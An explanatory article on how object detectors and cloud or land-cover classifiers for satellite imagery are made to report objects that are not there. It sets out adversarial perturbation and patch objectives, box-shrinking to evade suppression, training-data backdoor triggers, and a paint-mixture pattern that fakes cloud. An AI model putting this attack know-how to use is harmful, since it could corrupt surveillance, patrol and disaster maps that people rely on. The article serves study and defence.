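# False detections in aerial and satellite images: how adversarial patterns and synthetic scenes make software report objects that are not there

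## How software turns an overhead image into a list of objects

Satellites and aircraft collect far more imagery than people can look through, so organisations first run software over it to find ships, aircraft, vehicles, buildings, fires or clouds and produce a list or map of them. An object detector draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class and a confidence score. A land-cover segmentation model assigns a class such as water, forest or building to every pixel. A box or label for something that is not there is a false detection.

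Many false detections are plain mistakes, but others are caused deliberately. A creation attack is an input designed to cause false detections, while a hiding attack stops a detector from finding a real object. Researchers who have tested these attacks outdoors have mostly tested hiding attacks, and their results are weaker evidence about creation attacks than they may seem.

### From the sensor to the tile

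Sentinel-2, a European Space Agency (ESA) mission, is a convenient example because its processing is public. Its camera records 13 bands of light from the visible to the short-wave infrared, with pixels 10, 20 or 60 metres wide, according to Sentinel Hub's *Sentinel-2 L1C*. ESA's *Products and Algorithms* lists the next steps. Software unpacks the raw readings, roughly lines up the bands, corrects the brightness values and refines the camera geometry with known points on the ground. It then orthorectifies the image, shifting the pixels so that each sits at its true map position. ESA's *Algorithm overview* describes a later stage, in which the software removes the effect of the atmosphere and sorts the pixels into classes such as cloud, cloud shadow, vegetation, water and snow.

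Cloud screening is already a form of detection. ESA's *Level-2* explains that the software runs a series of threshold tests on how the scene reflects light, assigns a confidence to each, and ends with a probability of cloud. *A Generic On-Board AI Processing Chain for Earth Observation* (Foulon, Ramos Medina and colleagues, 2026) notes that the satellite Φsat-1 discards cloudy images in orbit. A false cloud detection on such a system could therefore lose the user a good image.

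The remaining image is still much too large for a detector to process at once. In *You Only Look Twice*, Van Etten (2018) worked with scenes of about 16,000 × 16,000 pixels, each covering 8 × 8 kilometres, and a detector that took in 416 × 416 pixels at a time. Shrinking the image to fit works badly. When Van Etten reduced a 4,000-pixel-wide aerial image to 416 pixels, a standard detector found none of the 1,142 cars in it. Software usually cuts the scene into full-resolution tiles instead, about 1,500 for each of Van Etten's scenes. His tiles overlap by 15 percent, so a small object cut by the edge of one tile appears whole in the next.

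### Scores and thresholds

Van Etten's detector descends from YOLO, which Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) introduced in *You Only Look Once*. YOLO lays a grid over the image, and every grid cell puts out a fixed number of boxes whether or not anything is there. Each box carries an objectness score, for whether the location holds any object at all, whatever its class. Redmon and colleagues trained this number towards zero where there is no object, and otherwise towards the degree of overlap between the box and the real object. Each cell also puts out class scores, which answer a conditional question: if there is an object here, how likely is it to be an aircraft, a boat or a car? The confidence for a class is the product of the two:

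confidence (aircraft) = objectness × Pr(aircraft | object)

A box with an objectness of 0.8 and an aircraft score of 0.9 gets a confidence of 0.72, the product of the two. A box with scores of 0.5 and 0.7 gets 0.35. The operator sets a confidence threshold, and the software discards every box below it. With a threshold of 0.4, only the first box reaches the map, while with 0.3 both do.

Van Etten's version has 26 × 26 cells with five boxes each, or 3,380 boxes per tile and about five million for a full scene. Nearly all of them cover background, and the software leaves them out of its results only because their scores are low. A creation attack on a detector of this design therefore just has to raise the scores of a few existing boxes above the threshold for reporting an object.

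Many later detectors have no separate objectness score. *TACO* (2024), a paper on hiding trucks from detectors, explains that YOLOv8 outputs class confidences directly. The attacks in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) therefore target objectness in YOLOv7 and class scores in YOLOv8 and YOLOv9. A result that depends on objectness may not hold for current models.

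Segmentation also uses thresholds. The wildfire model by Foulon and colleagues gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold of, say, 0.5 turns those scores into a map that labels each pixel as fire or no fire.

Where to put the threshold depends on which mistake hurts more. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the software reports. Suppose an airfield holds 50 aircraft and a detector gives these (invented) results:

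| Threshold | Boxes reported | Real aircraft among them | False detections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 32 | 31 | 1 | 97% | 62% |
| 0.4 | 45 | 40 | 5 | 89% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 60 | 46 | 14 | 77% | 92% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.3 finds six more aircraft and adds nine false ones. Van Etten got the best balance of precision and recall with a threshold between 0.3 and 0.4. Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues used 0.4 in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (2020), a study of hiding aircraft from drones. Foulon and colleagues' fire model, running on the hardware they intend for orbit, reached 92 percent precision and 97 percent recall on its test images, so about 8 in 100 of the pixels it marked as fire were something else. Precision also depends on how common the target is, since any aircraft a detector reports in an empty desert is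 false.

### Duplicates and delivery

The software now has to combine the separate lists of boxes from each tile, so it shifts each box by the position of its tile in the scene. If a tile's top-left corner is at row 1,370 and column 1,180 of the scene, a box at row 50 and column 100 of the tile moves to row 1,420 and column 1,280.

Objects in the overlap between tiles now have two boxes, and a detector may also have boxed one object several times within a tile. The standard remedy is non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats with the remaining boxes. It measures overlap as intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two 40 × 40 pixel boxes offset horizontally by 10 pixels share 1,200 pixels and cover 2,000, which gives 0.6. *Maritime Small Object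 Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* (2025) describes a typical setup with separate limits for overlap and confidence.

Newer detectors can skip this duplicate-removal step within a tile. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution*, a survey by Sapkota and Karkee (2025, revised September 2026), reports that YOLO26 and the larger YOLO27 models output one box per object without it. Duplicates from overlapping tiles still have to be merged. In either case, the step removes only duplicates, so a single false box on an empty runway remains.

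Delivering the list of detected objects is mostly routine. The pipeline in *Deep learning-based object detection of offshore platforms on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (2025) converts the boxes to map coordinates, gives each an identifier and exports them in GeoJSON, a common format for map data. For false detections, it matters more whether a person can still check the result. In the drone surveillance that Adhikari and colleagues envisage, an operator confirms or rejects each detection. Skylight, a free ship-monitoring service described by Beukema, Bastani and colleagues (2023) in *Satellite Imagery and AI*, shows users a small crop of the image around every vessel it reports. Its models favour precision over recall, because a patrol wastes fuel if it chases a vessel that doesn't exist.

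Other designs make the output harder to check. Foulon and colleagues want the satellite to run the model and send down the result instead of the image. A fire map needs 1 bit per pixel, compared with 208 bits for all 13 Sentinel-2 bands, but an analyst who receives only the map has no image to check it against. Some recent systems use a vision-language model, a general model that answers questions about images. *Exploiting answer-invariant redundancies in satellite imagery for efficient VLM inference on edge* (2026) describes one that divides an image into 64 tiles and answers a multiple-choice question about how many aircraft are visible. If the count includes an aircraft that isn't there, the user has no box to inspect.

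### What is different about looking down

Objects in overhead images are small. The ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers, is about 30 centimetres in the sharpest commercial satellite images that Van Etten lists and 3 or 4 metres in coarser ones. Even at 30 centimetres, a car is only about 15 pixels long. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LEVIRDet*, assembled 2.56 million labelled objects in 174,488 images, or about 15 per image. A quarter of the objects measure less than 16 pixels across, and 62 percent less than 32. Objects this small show little detail that could distinguish them from lookalikes.

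A car can appear at any size in a street-level photograph, but a satellite image has a nearly fixed ground sample distance (the distance on the ground that each pixel covers), so software can calculate a supposed aircraft's length in metres. Van Etten's first model reported false runways because highways resemble runways at the wrong scale. Van Etten considered deleting any "airport" about 50 metres across, but instead adopted a separate airport detector that worked at a coarser scale.

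Many sensors also record signals that people cannot see. Foulon and colleagues' fire model had a recall of 20 percent when trained on visible light alone, and 91 percent when trained on blue light and two short-wave infrared bands. Radar satellites such as Sentinel-1 measure reflected radio energy, and in their images a ship, a rock and an oil platform can look much alike. Beukema and colleagues gave their radar model older images of the same place so that it could learn to discount anything that never moves. Anyone trying to create a false detection has to know which of these signals the model uses, because a printed pattern controls visible colour and perhaps little else.

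### Wrong about the image, wrong about the ground

"The software reported an aircraft that wasn't there" can describe two quite different failures.

Sometimes the model reports an object that isn't in the image. In *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020), a detector that examined one window at a time reported an extra aircraft where the wing tips of two real ones fell in the same window. Anyone looking at the image could see that there was no aircraft at that spot.

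At other times the image does not match what was on the ground. If a forger uses a generative model to add an airliner to an empty apron, a detector that draws a box around the airliner has read the pixels correctly. Precision, as researchers usually measure it, does not count this as an error, because the people who prepare test data label objects by looking at the images and would mark the fake airliner as real.

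A rough way to tell whether a false detection comes from the model or the image is to show the same pixels to a skilled analyst. If the analyst sees no aircraft, the model is at fault, and a second look or a better model may fix the error. If the analyst sees one too, the correction has to come from outside the image, such as from the file's origin, another satellite's pass or a visit to the site. This test works poorly for very coarse images. One of Skylight's sensors has 750-metre pixels, so a fishing boat at night appears as one or two bright dots that a person can't tell from other lights. The service compares its detections with the positions that ships broadcast by radio, but a missing broadcast doesn't show that a detection is false, since boats that have stopped broadcasting are the ones analysts most want to find.

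An adversarial patch is a pattern, confined to one area, that is computed to alter a model's output wherever it appears. It causes a model error: the camera accurately records a printed sheet and a person sees one, but the software reports a vehicle. A plywood aircraft is harder to classify, since the image is accurate and the model's reading is reasonable, yet there is no real aircraft. In practice it is more like a forged image, because it may also fool the analyst.

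### What an attacker can touch

Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, divide attacks on overhead imagery by when they happen. A physical attack changes the scene, or the way the sensor images it, before capture. It may need no access to anyone's computers, but the pattern has to survive printing, weather, optics and all the processing described above. A digital attack changes pixel values after capture. This gives the attacker much finer control and allows adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to many pixels. However, the attacker must either gain access to the file between the sensor and the model or supply a false file that someone else accepts.

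Attackers can also insert or alter training examples, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls data poisoning. Yang and colleagues took their images from existing public collections, a common practice, so a tampered collection could in principle affect models whose builders had no contact with the attacker. Yang's team also revised or newly drew more than 90 percent of the labels, which would catch some kinds of tampering.

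The attacker's knowledge matters as much as access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate which pixel changes will raise a chosen score. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks these parameters and must either send the model images and study its outputs, or compute the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real target. Gray-box attacks lie in between. NIST considers white-box access a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case, and black-box attacks the most practical. This assessment is fair for a secret military system but less so for Skylight, whose models are open source, a choice that Beukema and colleagues say they did not take lightly.

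### Three views of the danger

People who agree on these facts still disagree about what to worry about. Some think engineered patterns are a serious threat, because an attacker who can raise a detector's scores can fill a map with objects that do not exist. Others think forged images are more dangerous, because a good forgery deceives the analyst as well as the software. Still others think ordinary error matters more than either, because whitecaps, rocks and unfamiliar terrain cause false detections every day with no attacker involved.

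Four questions distinguish the kinds of false detection. The first is whether a pattern on the ground still fools the software when a sensor captures it from overhead. If it does, the second is whether a plain decoy, which needs no computation, would work as well. The third is whether operators can filter out false detections, and whether the same filter catches an adversarial patch, a forged image and a rock. The fourth is how false detections affect a system that scans at scale, where even a low error rate may produce more of them than analysts can check.

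## The view that engineered patterns are a serious threat: creating objects that do not exist

Researchers who build attacks on object detectors worry about them because false detections are easy to create. An attack only has to raise the confidence scores of a few candidate boxes above the detector's reporting threshold, and anyone with a copy of the model can calculate which pixel changes will do it. The attacker can make the changes too faint for an analyst to notice, or confine them to one small patch. Reusing a finished pattern takes almost no effort. In *Daedalus*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) name military object recognition as one of the uses in which large numbers of false detections could do serious harm.

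Those who consider the threat serious add that attackers may not need to steal the target's model, because they may already have a copy. Wang and colleagues searched 1,696 object-detection projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 1,561 of them used one of seven detectors, many with the same ready-trained parameters. The search is from 2019 and covers public projects, so it is weak evidence about what imagery agencies run today.

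### Why small changes add up

It seems odd that a change nobody can see could turn bare tarmac into an aircraft, but simple arithmetic explains most of it. A detector first computes a raw number for each box, the logit, and then converts it to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and large negative logits give scores near 0. Suppose a box on empty tarmac scores 0.02, which corresponds to a logit of −3.89. Suppose also that this logit is just a weighted sum of the pixel values in a 64 × 64 window. With three colours that makes 12,288 values, each between 0 and 1, and say the weights have an average absolute size of 0.05. The attacker now shifts every value by 2/255, or two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, going up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every shift pushes the logit the same way:

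12,288 × 0.05 × 2/255 ≈ 4.82

The logit rises to 0.93 and the score to about 0.72, well above a reporting threshold of 0.4. Each value contributes only 0.0004 on average.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because most of the shifts cancel out. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.05, random shifts of 2/255 typically move the logit by about 0.04, and the score stays near 0.02. A detector can therefore work well on images from a noisy sensor and still fail when someone chooses the direction of each shift.

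A patch has to change each pixel value more, because it covers fewer of them. A 16 × 16 pixel patch contains only 768 values, so by the same calculation, shifting each by 2/255 would raise the logit by just 0.3. But a patch doesn't have to be faint, so the attacker can shift each value by half the full range, which raises the logit in this toy model by 19.

Real detectors are not weighted sums. They pass the image through many layers, each of which can amplify a change before handing it on. Mathematicians describe the worst case with a Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

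‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖δ‖

holds for every image x and every change δ. Here g is the network, and the bars measure the overall size of a change. The constant for a whole network is at most the product of the constants of its layers, so twenty layers that each stretch a change by up to 1.5 could together stretch it by up to 3,300. This is a ceiling, and an actual change may grow far less.

*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) tested whether limiting amplification helps, using a detector in which almost none of the layers that lead to the class scores can amplify changes in their input. Performance was measured by mean average precision (mAP), a number from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall over all thresholds. On runway images from flight simulators, a creation attack cut the mAP of an ordinary detector from 95.1 to 4.3, and that of the constrained one from 94.8 to 45.8.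 This is good evidence that amplification is a large part of the problem, although the constrained detector still lost about half its performance. On a standard set of everyday photographs, which are harder, the constraint lowered mAP from 78.7 to 56.6 even without an attack.

### What the two kinds of attack optimise

Write s_i(x) for the confidence of candidate box i on image x, and τ for the reporting threshold. The attacker looks for a change δ, within some size limit, that meets one of these conditions:

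- Creation attack: s_i(x + δ) ≥ τ for at least one box i on empty ground.
- Hiding attack: s_i(x + δ) < τ for every box i on the real object.

A condition that simply holds or fails gives no hint about which way to change a pixel. Attackers therefore replace it with a smooth quantity, usually the detector's own training loss, which measures how far the output is from a given list of objects. In ordinary training, the image stays fixed and the software adjusts the model to lower the loss. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, reversed this. They fixed the model and adjusted the image a little at a time, each time moving every pixel value in whichever direction helped. Their two objectives amount to:

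- Hiding: minimise L(x + δ, an empty list).
- Creation: maximise L(x + δ, the objects the detector found in the clean image).

The creation objective pushes the detector's output as far as possible from the original. Nearly all candidate boxes were originally empty, so filling them greatly increases the loss.

The formula also implies that false objects will tend to appear first where the detector already gives the background some chance of being an object. An empty box with objectness C contributes −ln(1 − C) to the loss, and the slope of that term with respect to the logit is C, so a box at 0.2 gets ten times the gradient of a box at 0.02. In an aerial scene, the first false objects would probably appear at the same sheds and road markings that cause ordinary errors.

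Chow and colleagues changed each pixel value by at most 0.031, about 8 of the 255 brightness steps, over ten rounds. Their creation attack filled photographs with high-confidence boxes where there were no objects, while their hiding attack removed the boxes around real ones. They point out that the first severely reduces precision and the second recall. However, the creation attack does not control the class or location of the false objects, so an attacker who wants the software to report an airliner on a particular parking stand needs a more specific method.

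They computed these changes separately for each image, which took 0.37 seconds for a hiding attack. They also computed a single universal perturbation for hiding objects, which can be applied to any image. This took 8 hours beforehand and about a thousandth of a second per image afterwards. It was weaker than the image-specific attack, cutting the mAP of one YOLOv3 detector from 83.4 to 14.2 rather than to 0.3. A later paper on the same method, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020), extends universal perturbations to attacks that create false objects.

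### Choosing what appears, and how much of it

An attacker can make a detector report a particular class of object by optimising a patch towards a false label. In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) started with a patch that researchers at Google had designed to make image classifiers report a toaster. It had no effect on Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes roughly 20,000 regions per image and then classifies them. Liu and colleagues concluded that a patch has to attack the placing of boxes and the choice of class together. They set the patch's square as the "correct" box and, for example, "tv" as the correct class, then altered the patch over many training images until the detector's output matched these targets.

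In four example photographs, a 20 × 20 pixel patch in the corner made Faster R-CNN report a television at the patch, with a probability of at least 0.997, and miss every real object. The main result, a fall in mAP from 75.1 to 0.98, mostly reflects the missed objects rather than the false television.

A more serious problem with these numbers, according to Lee and Kolter (2019) in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, is that the DPatch method never limited the patch's colours to the range a real image can contain. Some of its pixels could therefore be brighter than white or darker than black. In the toy sum above, this is like removing the limit on how far each value can shift. The most striking claim in *DPatch* is that a patch computed on Faster R-CNN also worked on YOLO, cutting its mAP from 65.7 to 0.02. That result is weak evidence of what a genuine image file could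 do, and weaker evidence of what a printed sheet could do. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) credits Song and colleagues with the first physical patches against detectors, which included both a creation and a disappearance attack involving stop signs.

Wang and colleagues wanted as many false boxes as possible. Raising scores is not sufficient for this, because non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes overlapping duplicates, would remove most of the new boxes. YOLOv3 puts out 10,647 candidates per image, and many of them overlap. The Daedalus attack therefore raises confidence and shrinks the boxes at the same time, by minimising the average over all boxes in the chosen classes of

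(confidence − 1)² + (box area / image area)²

Two 40 × 40 pixel boxes offset by 10 pixels have an overlap of 0.6, so suppression with a limit of 0.5 would delete one of them. If both shrink to 8 × 8 pixels around the same centres, they no longer touch, and suppression keeps both.

Against YOLOv3, at least 90 percent of the boxes were false even at the attack's weakest setting, and the share reached 99.9 percent at the strongest settings. Suppression that lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them did no better in a test on one image. Wang and colleagues also count surplus boxes on real objects as false positives, so some of the boxes counted as false mark objects that are really there.

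Daedalus has two weaknesses that matter for overhead images. If the detector has no suppression step, as with YOLO26, shrinking the boxes does not help the attacker within a tile, though raising the scores may still work. A simple size check would also discard many of the shrunken boxes, since an "aircraft" 8 pixels long at 30 centimetres per pixel measures only 2.4 metres.

Transfer between detectors is the weakest part of the case for all-purpose creation attacks. Chow and colleagues illustrate this with a single photograph of a cyclist. Changes computed on one detector, SSD300, produced many false objects in its close relative SSD512 but failed against a YOLOv3 model. Wang and colleagues also found transfer between unlike detectors difficult, so they computed one pattern against three popular detectors at once, and it worked on all three. This helps against an unknown system only if that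 system runs one of the three or something very similar. Their argument therefore depends heavily on their census of GitHub projects, in which they counted the three detectors in 55 percent of the projects.

### Triggers learned in training

An attacker who can influence training can plant a weakness in the model instead of having to find one once it is finished. This planted weakness, called a backdoor, is a hidden response that the model learns from tampered training data. The model behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the image.

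Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) introduced backdoors for object detectors in *BadDet*, including the "object generation attack". They pasted a half-transparent chessboard, 9 × 9 pixels, at a random spot in 10 percent of the training images, and added a "person" box, 30 × 60 pixels and centred on the chessboard, to each altered image's labels. They then trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 in the usual way on two collections of everyday photographs. When the trained detectors were tested, between 95 and 98 percent of chessboards produced a false person. The average confidence of these boxes was above 0.95, so no sensible threshold would remove them.

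The owner of such a model would have little reason to suspect tampering, because its performance on clean images stayed close to that of an untampered model. Chan and colleagues also retrained their models on a different, clean dataset, which is a common way to adapt a downloaded model to a new task. The trigger still produced a false person 92 to 94 percent of the time. They suggest that the backdoor survives because the model only has to memorise the trigger, and nothing in the new data would make it unlearn the trigger.

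The trigger can also be almost anything. Pictures of a watermelon or the sun worked about as well as the chessboard, and a nearly invisible version still worked. An adversarial patch, in contrast, has to match the weaknesses of a particular model. Being able to choose the trigger ought to help an attacker who needs a shape simple enough to survive printing and being viewed from far away through the atmosphere. However, according to *BadDet+* (2026), later researchers found that synthetic triggers like BadDet's carry over poorly to the physical world, and they had to add photographs of real triggers to the training data to improve the results.

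Defences against backdoors in detectors are still fairly immature. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most existing methods come from image classification and assume one label per image, which does not hold for a detector's output. Chan and colleagues proposed a check that blends pieces of other objects into each reported box and looks for boxes whose class hardly changes, since a trigger tends to dominate whatever surrounds it. In a test of the object generation attack on 1,000 images, half of them tampered, the check correctly classified about 91 percent as clean or tampered. Tampered images would be a tiny share of a real archive, so most of the check's alarms there would be mistaken.

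### Is creation easier than hiding?

People who worry about creation attacks often argue that these attacks must be easier than hiding attacks, because a creation attack needs only one box out of thousands to cross the threshold, while a hiding attack has to suppress every box on the object. If that is right, the many successful hiding experiments would suggest that creation is at least as practical.

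The argument is somewhat convincing when the attacker does not care where the false object appears. A full satellite scene has millions of candidate boxes, and a few of the empty ones will already score just below the detection threshold, so a very small change is enough to push one over it.

This argument is much weaker for an object at a chosen place. A threshold of 0.4 corresponds to a logit of −0.41. If a box on the chosen patch of ground starts at 0.02, its logit has to rise by 3.5, and if it starts at 0.001, by 6.5. The logit of a real aircraft detected at 0.9 has to fall by only 2.6. A hiding attack has to lower several boxes, but this is easier than their number suggests because they depend on nearly the same pixels, so a change that lowers one will usually lower its neighbours.

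Chow et al. and Lébé et al. each ran creation and hiding attacks under the same limits on how much they could change the image. The table gives the mAP of undefended detectors, so a lower number means a more damaging attack. Because the two teams measured the size of the change differently, only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Source | Detector | Images | No attack | Creation | Hiding |
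|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | YOLOv3 (Darknet) | Everyday photographs (VOC) | 83.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Chow and colleagues | YOLOv3 (MobileNet) | Everyday photographs (VOC) | 72.5 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Chow and colleagues | SSD300 | Everyday photographs (VOC) | 78.1 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| Chow and colleagues | SSD512 | Everyday photographs (VOC) | 79.8 | 8.3 | 9.9 |
| Chow and colleagues | YOLOv3 (Darknet) | Everyday photographs (COCO) | 54.9 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
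| Lébé and colleagues | SSD | Everyday photographs (VOC) | 78.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Lébé and colleagues | SSD | Street scenes (KITTI) | 79.8 | 21.1 | 32.7 |
| Lébé and colleagues | SSD | Simulated runways (LARD) | 95.1 | 4.3 | 16.0 |

Hiding real objects did more damage than creating false ones in four of the five tests by Chow and colleagues, but creation did more in all three tests by Lébé and colleagues. Which is easier seems to depend on the detector and the images.

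mAP is also a poor measure of creation. It depends on how the detector ranks its boxes, so false boxes reduce it only if they outrank real ones. Suppose a detector finds all ten real aircraft with a confidence of 0.9, and an attack adds a hundred false ones at 0.5. Average precision for aircraft remains perfect because all the real ones rank first, but an operator with a threshold of 0.4 still gets a list in which 91 percent of the aircraft do not exist. The false boxes from the creation attacks in the table must have outranked the real objects or displaced them. A fair comparison would instead count false boxes above the confidence threshold used in practice.

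The backdoor results are clearer evidence that creating objects is easier than hiding them. Chan and colleagues' triggers produced a false person at least 95 percent of the time, but hid a real person only 55 to 80 percent of the time. The hiding attack did worse even though it used a larger trigger and tampered with twice the share of images. They argue this is because learning to recognise a trigger is simpler than learning to cancel the features of a real object. This is plausible, but it concerns what a model can learn in training, so we can't infer much from it about fooling a model that nobody has tampered with.

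*PHANTOM* (2025) describes distorted road art that makes detectors in cars report vehicles that aren't there. On its measure of sustained success, the road art scored 4.7 times as high as ShapeShifter, an earlier attack that alters stop signs so that detectors misread or miss them. The two attacks have different targets and goals, so the ratio doesn't isolate the advantage of creating false objects over making detectors misread or miss real ones. The road art also depends on the viewing angle, which is very different from a satellite than from a car.

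Attackers also have difficulty controlling what the detector reports. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) explains that several earlier targeted methods start from an object the detector has already found and raise the score of a different class. These methods cannot work on an image with no objects, such as one of an empty airfield. Making a detector report a believable aircraft on a bare runway is harder than scattering false boxes over a busy scene, but it would be more useful for deception.

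### What researchers have tried on overhead images

Most of the results so far come from everyday photographs. The closest match to the feared attack is *Adversarial patch-based false positive creation attacks against aerial imagery object detectors*, by Tang and colleagues in *Neurocomputing*. They designed patches to produce false detections in aerial images, whereas most earlier work on aerial patches had tried to hide aircraft or vehicles. They used a two-stage method and included a physical trial at reduced scale. The idea therefore no longer rests only on extrapolation from street photographs, but a reduced-scale trial leaves out much of what lies between a patch on the ground and a sensor in orbit.

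Other attacks on overhead images produce false detections as a by-product. *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection* (2023) tested patches against four detectors on two large overhead-image datasets, DIOR and DOTA. The optimisation pushes the box around a real object sideways until it no longer overlaps its original position. The detector then misses a ship in the harbour and reports one on empty water instead. An operator who only counts ships would not notice the error, but a patrol sent to the reported coordinates would find no ship.

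Radar images are vulnerable in a similar way. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) groups the effects of a patch on radar detectors into three types: lowered confidence, missed objects and numerous false alarms. The same method produced all three, which suggests that an attacker may have limited control over which one occurs.

The runway experiment by Lébé and colleagues is the best-measured creation result on anything like an aerial view, although its images simulate the view from an approaching aircraft. Most contain one very small object, as is typical of overhead images. The images had 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, and the limit on the total change was so tight that, spread evenly, it would alter each value by about a seventh of one brightness step. An ordinary 8-bit file cannot record a change that small. The attack can concentrate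 its changes on fewer pixels, and some satellite products, including Sentinel-2's with 16 bits per band, can record much fainter changes. Still, the result is better evidence of the detector's sensitivity than of what an attacker could deliver. The experiment also assumes that the attacker has white-box access and can edit the file after capture.

Much of the recent aerial work is still about hiding objects. In *The Vanishing-Truth Patch*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) optimise a single patch to hide objects that appear at many sizes, because earlier patches worked well only at some scales. A patch designed to create false detections would probably face the same problem, since the attacker rarely knows how many pixels wide it will be in the final image.

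Backdoors have also been shown in models for overhead imagery, but not yet the kind that creates an object from nothing. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes triggers that make a model assign the wrong land-use class to a whole scene. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *OOBA*, present what they call the first backdoor designed specifically for detectors of objects in overhead images. Their tampered labels either shift a box from its object to the surrounding background or change the object's class. Either change can produce a false detection, but each needs a real object to start from.

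The dimensions used in the object generation attack would suit overhead images well. At 30 centimetres per pixel, the chessboard trigger would be 2.7 metres wide and the false box 9 × 18 metres, about the size of a small aircraft. Tampering with the training data would be harder. To alter a tenth of a collection as large as LEVIRDet, an attacker would have to label a piece of empty ground in each of about 17,000 images, and a team that redraws most of its labels, as LEVIRDet's builders did, would have a good chance of noticing. It would be easier for the attacker to offer a trained model for download, since the people who adopt it may never see the labels it was trained on.

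## The same view applied to clouds and land cover

A detector leaves most of an image unlabelled, so an attacker can add a false aircraft without touching the real ones. A model that classifies whole scenes or single pixels usually has to choose one class from a fixed list every time, and it chooses the class with the highest logit, the raw number behind a score. To make it report class c, an attacker therefore needs

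z_c > z_j for every other class j

where z is the logit. The false class doesn't have to clear a reporting threshold, but it always displaces another class. A hectare of false forest is also a missing hectare of farmland or water, so creating one class hides another.

How hard it is to change a label depends on the gap between the logits of the leading classes. Suppose a model gives a patch of scrubland a score of 0.48 for scrub and 0.45 for forest. The gap is ln(0.48/0.45), or about 0.06. If the model gives an airport apron 0.98 for bare ground and 0.001 for forest, the gap is 6.9, about a hundred times larger. False forest should therefore appear most easily at the edges of woods and other ambiguous ground, where an analyst would be least surprised to see it.

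### A false cloud that costs the user the image

In the most fully worked example, *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, Du, Law and colleagues (2021) designed a painted pattern that makes a model report cloud over clear ground. They modelled their target on CloudScout, the network designed for ESA's Φsat-1. CloudScout labels each whole image as cloudy or not cloudy, and the satellite sends down only the clear ones. This is a creation attack, but in practice it would hide everything else in the image.

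Du and colleagues built their own copy of the detector from its published design. It is a small network that reads three of Sentinel-2's 13 bands: band 1 (coastal aerosol, a deep blue), band 2 (blue) and band 8 (near-infrared). To train and test it, they cut 513 Sentinel-2 scenes with existing cloud masks into four images each, for a total of 2,052 images of 512 × 512 pixels. At 20 metres per pixel, each image is 10.24 kilometres across.

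They first trained the network to call an image cloudy if clouds covered more than 30 percent of it, so that its early layers would learn the shapes of clouds. They then raised the threshold to 70 percent and retrained only the final layers. The finished copy was 95.07 percent accurate, with a false positive rate of 2.46 percent. Even without an attacker, a satellite with this model would discard about one clear image in 40.

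A printed colour would not be enough to fool this detector, because the pattern also has to look right in the near-infrared. The team bought 80 exterior paints, measured with a spectrometer how much light each reflects at every wavelength, multiplied the result by the spectrum of sunlight and averaged it over each Sentinel-2 band. Every paint then had 13 numbers, c. Each pixel p of the pattern is a weighted average of the paints, with positive weights w that add up to 1:

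p = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₈₀c₈₀

The optimisation adjusts the weights, so it can't produce a colour outside the range of the real paints. Stripes of separate paints inside one 20-metre square would average roughly this way, because the sensor records their combined light, but paints stirred together in a tin don't average as neatly. The sunlight step is more doubtful, because the satellite images record reflectance, from which the software has already divided out the sunlight. The painted pixels may therefore be on a slightly different scale from the ground around them.

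Du and colleagues then minimised a loss with three parts:

loss = Ψ + 5Φ + 0.05Ω

- Ψ is the cloud term. It adds up −ln(cloud score) over the training images, so an image with a score of 0.05 contributes 3.0 and one with a score of 0.95 only 0.05.
- Φ measures how hard the pattern is to paint. It is the average distance between each pixel and the nearest single paint, so it favours pixels that need little mixing.
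- Ω measures how visible the pattern is. It compares the pattern's red, green and blue values with those of a piece of the landscape where the attacker wants to put it.

The cloud term and the camouflage term both depend on blue light, so they conflict in that band. Only the cloud term depends on near-infrared, which people cannot see, so the pattern can look like cloud to the detector in that band.

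The team optimised the patterns on 2,000 clear images and tested them on 400 others, all of which the detector had correctly classified as clear. They pasted a 100 × 100 pixel pattern into each image, varying its position, rotation, brightness and noise.

| Pattern | Clear test images called cloudy | Average cloud score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.05 |
| Any band values, paintable or not | 97% | 0.95 |
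| Mixtures of real paints | 88% | 0.83 |
| Mixtures close to single paints | 81% | 0.75 |
| Mixtures camouflaged against hills | 86% | 0.80 |
| Mixtures camouflaged against desert | 75% | 0.73 |
| Close to single paints, camouflaged against hills | 72% | 0.70 |
| Close to single paints, camouflaged against desert | 63% | 0.61 |

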